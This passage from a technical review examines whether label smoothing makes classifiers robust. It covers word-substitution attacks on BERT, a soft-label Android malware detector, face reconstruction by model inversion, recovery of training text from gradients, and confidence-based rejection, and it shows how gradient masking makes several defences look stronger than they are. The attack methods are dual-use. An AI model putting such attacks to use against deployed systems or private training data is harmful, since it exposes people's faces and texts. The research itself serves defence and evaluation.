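| AG News | 88.3% / 77.5% | 74.8% / 62.8% | 52.7% / 30.5% | 98.6% / 68.9% |
| SNLI | 96.5% / 96.2% | 75.0% / 74.8% | 99.1% / 91.9% | 96.1% / 86.4% |

Smoothing lowered every attack success rate and changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The gains were much larger against the two attacks that use gradients. On Yelp, SemAttack fooled the smoothed model on only 36% of texts, while TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, fooled it on 93%. The two attacks allow different word changes, so they are not strictly comparable. But without smoothing their success rates were only six points apart, which suggests that smoothing mostly made SemAttack's search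 fail.

The strongest attack in each row gives a more cautious estimate. Under that attack, the smoothed model's robust accuracy is at most 21% on AG News, 10% on SST-2, 7% on Yelp and 3% on SNLI. The AG News result improves on the roughly 1% robust accuracy of an unsmoothed model, but none of these models is safe to expose to an attacker.

Smoothing helped less when the test texts came from a different dataset than the training texts. It lowered TextFooler's success against BERT by about two points at most, and not at all when a model trained on one set of film reviews classified another. Smoothing with α = 0.1 had nearly the full effect on AG News (78.4% under TextFooler) but little effect on the other datasets. Goibert and Dohmatob's adversarial rule, which gives the removed probability to the least likely class, did no better than uniform smoothing under TextFooler (77.7%). On ALBERT,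 a related model, smoothing cut TextFooler's success on AG News from 77.7% to 56.7% but raised BAE's on SST-2 from 60.2% to 65.0%.

### Can a word search be misled too?

TextFooler does not compute gradients, so misleading gradients cannot weaken it. With two classes, changing only the scale of the logits would not weaken it either, because the attack would still try the same words in the same order.

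That weakens the masking objection but doesn't remove it. Both output-based attacks are greedy, which means that at each step they keep the change that lowers the score most. If smoothing flattens the scores around a text so that no single change makes much difference, the search can settle on the wrong words even though another pair would have worked. PGD can fail in a similar way on continuous inputs, by getting stuck near its starting point.

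Text offers a check that images lack, because the possible changes are finite. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 1,175 versions with one or two words changed. A computer can try them all, without relying on scores that could mislead the search. Testing short reviews this way would show how much of the remaining gain is real, at least for small edits.

### Malware and a forest's opinion

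*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes an Android malware detector that won a 2025 competition on robustness to altered features. The detector represents each app by about 1.46 million yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contains. The attacker may change 25, 50 or 100 of these features and can query the detector's scores without limit.

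Their soft labels come from a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. If y is 1 for malware and 0 for a harmless app, and f(x) is the forest's estimated probability of malware, the target is

(1 − λ) y + λ f(x)

With λ = 0.2, a malware sample that the forest scores at 0.95 gets a target of 0.99, and one it scores at 0.6 gets 0.92. Uniform smoothing at α = 0.2 would give both a target of 0.9. The method is therefore closer to distillation than to uniform smoothing, though its teacher is simpler than its student. The table shows the share of malware caught by each of several neural networks of the same design.

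| Training | False alarms | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.4% | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.5% | 77.4% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.8% | 79.3% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Adversarial training | 1.1% | 81.4% | 31.4% | 17.3% | 10.0% |

Mild softening gained five points against attacks that made 25 changes and three points against those that made 50. With 1,250 malicious apps in the test, the gain against 100 changes is within sampling error. At λ = 0.4 most of the benefit is gone, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that high values reduced robustness. The networks also differ in how readily they flag apps, and a detector that flags more apps will catch more altered malware. Setting each network's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate would make the comparison fairer.

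Strong softening may hurt because the student then relies heavily on its teacher, the random forest, and can inherit the forest's weaknesses. In the competition tests, a random forest detected only 5.3% of malware after 25 changes, a third of the one-hot network's rate.

The winning system still used λ = 0.5, but combined it with adversarial training and passed each app through a sequence of networks. It caught 19.9% of malware after 100 changes, compared with 5.4% for the runner-up. The comparison doesn't include a version of the system without softened labels, so how much they contributed is unknown. The sequence is also meant to hinder the attacker's step-by-step search, so an attack designed for the sequence might lower the detection rate.

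### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a classifier that recognises people to try to find out what one of them looks like. The attacker usually searches the possible outputs of an image generator for a face that the classifier confidently assigns to that person.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that ordinary smoothing makes this easier. They also tried a negative α. With α = −0.05 and ten classes, the correct class would get 1.045 and each wrong class −0.005, so the targets are no longer probabilities. The table shows results for a 152-layer network on two sets of celebrity faces. "Reconstructed" is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person. The last three columns give the success rates of adversarial attacks at 8/255, with ten steps for PGD.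 An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts a particular wrong person.

| Faces and α | Test accuracy | Reconstructed | FGSM, untargeted | PGD, untargeted | PGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 70.1% | 100% | 92.4% |
| FaceScrub, 0 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 96.1% | 100% | 99.95% |
| FaceScrub, −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 98.5% |
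| CelebA, 0.1 | 95.1% | 92.9% | 97.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| CelebA, 0 | 87.1% | 81.8% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA, −0.05 | 83.6% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 92.1% |

Struppek and colleagues link the extra leakage to the tight clusters that smoothing produces. In a two-dimensional example, a smoothed network was confident only near its training points. An attacker who maximised confidence therefore ended up at a distance of 0.65 from one of them, compared with 3.23 for one-hot training.

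Higher accuracy may account for part of the leakage. With only ten training pictures per person on FaceScrub, smoothing raised successful reconstructions from 42.6% to 60.4%, but it also raised test accuracy from 66.1% to 81.5%. When training was stopped early to bring the networks to about 92% accuracy, the smoothed network leaked slightly less than the one trained on one-hot labels (87.2% against 89.7%). However, the smoothed network had trained for only four epochs, so this comparison doesn't settle whether accuracy explains the leakage.

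### What negative smoothing hides

Struppek and colleagues conclude that negative smoothing also makes networks more robust to adversarial examples, but the results of their own targeted attacks contradict this. On FaceScrub, the targeted attack made the network identify 98.5% of faces as a chosen wrong person, while the untargeted attack, for which any wrong person would do, succeeded on 13.9%. The untargeted attack therefore missed adversarial examples for about 85% of faces.

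The cause is probably the same one that made defensive distillation fail. With negative smoothing, every extra unit of logit gap lowers the loss by at least |α|/K, however wide the gap already is. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that the loss therefore has no minimum, and they could not train stably with it. Struppek and colleagues achieved stable training by starting without smoothing and introducing the negative values gradually.

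This saturates the softmax, so an untargeted attack on cross-entropy has almost no gradient to follow. A targeted attack still has a gradient because its objective is to raise the probability of a wrong class from near 0.

Their tests could therefore detect masking, but only through the table's columns for targeted attacks. The one attack that used no gradients changed a single pixel and was too weak to help detect it, succeeding on at most 21% of faces on any network. Ordinary smoothing again gave some protection against FGSM but none against untargeted PGD, which succeeded every time on all six smoothed networks.

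The privacy gain has a similar weakness, because negative smoothing made the network's scores less useful to an attacker but left the information in the network. The success rate of an inversion attack that used the scores fell from 52% against an ordinary network to 19% against a negatively smoothed one. An attack that used only predicted labels succeeded about as often against the smoothed network (48.7%) as against the ordinary one (49.0%).

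*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) increased the white-box attack's step size tenfold and added a small negative smoothing term to its loss, which keeps the gradient from vanishing at high confidence. Against a negatively smoothed FaceScrub network, the share of successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Struppek and colleagues had tried larger steps and a cross-entropy loss separately, and neither raised the share above 24%.

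Some protection may remain. An undefended FaceScrub network leaked 96.9% under the adapted attacks. On CelebA, a network trained with negative smoothing leaked 35.9%, about half the figure for an undefended network on that dataset, though a better attack could narrow that gap too. *Rank Matters* (2024) reports that the protection weakened when the classifier was pretrained on another large set of faces instead of on ImageNet.

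Smith and colleagues trained some networks, including the negatively smoothed ones, without adversarial training. AutoAttack at 0.031 reduced the accuracy of nearly all of these to almost zero. They also found that more robust networks generally leaked more recognisable faces. If greater robustness causes this leakage, a soft target that truly made a network robust could also make it less private.

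Smoothing also does not protect training text from an attacker who can see the gradients sent out during shared training. *MineGrad* (2026) reports recovering every token of 16-token texts from a language model's gradients at each α from 0.1 to 0.4, and 76% to 78% of the tokens in 32-token texts. Smoothing shrinks the quantity that the attack relies on only from 1 to 1 − α/K, which is still 0.96 with K = 10 classes and α = 0.4.

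### Knowing when to reject an input

A classifier can also protect its users by declining to answer when it is unsure. This requires it to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and smoothing makes confidence a less reliable guide to which answers are right. Xia and colleagues trained a 50-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet at several smoothing strengths, then tested them on a mixture of ordinary pictures and sketches of the same classes. The table gives each network's error rate on the 10% of pictures where it was most confident.

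| α | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Smoothing slightly improved overall accuracy on ImageNet, so the damage is to the ranking. The same effect appeared in street-scene labelling, customer records and film reviews, though it was milder on customer records.

This happens because smoothing changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the highest logit. Compared with one-hot training, the gradient rises by α − α/K when the network is right and falls by α/K when it is wrong. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, it rises by 0.0999 or falls by 0.0001. Smoothing therefore holds down the top logit on right answers but barely affects it on wrong ones, so confident mistakes move up the ranking.

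One repair that takes little computation is to divide the top logit by a measure of the overall size of all the logits and use the result as the confidence score. This recovered most of the lost performance in smoothed networks but did little for networks trained on one-hot labels. It doesn't change any predicted class, so it cannot make a network harder to fool.

Yang and colleagues found that BERT's average confidence on successfully attacked SST-2 reviews fell from 78% to 64% with label smoothing, and they interpreted this as a reduction in overconfident errors. But with two classes and α = 0.45, the training target is only 77.5% confidence even on clean reviews. Lower confidence on attacked texts helps a system reject them only if confidence on clean texts stays clearly higher. Even then, an attacker who knows the rejection threshold can keep changing words until the model's confidence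 in the wrong answer exceeds it.
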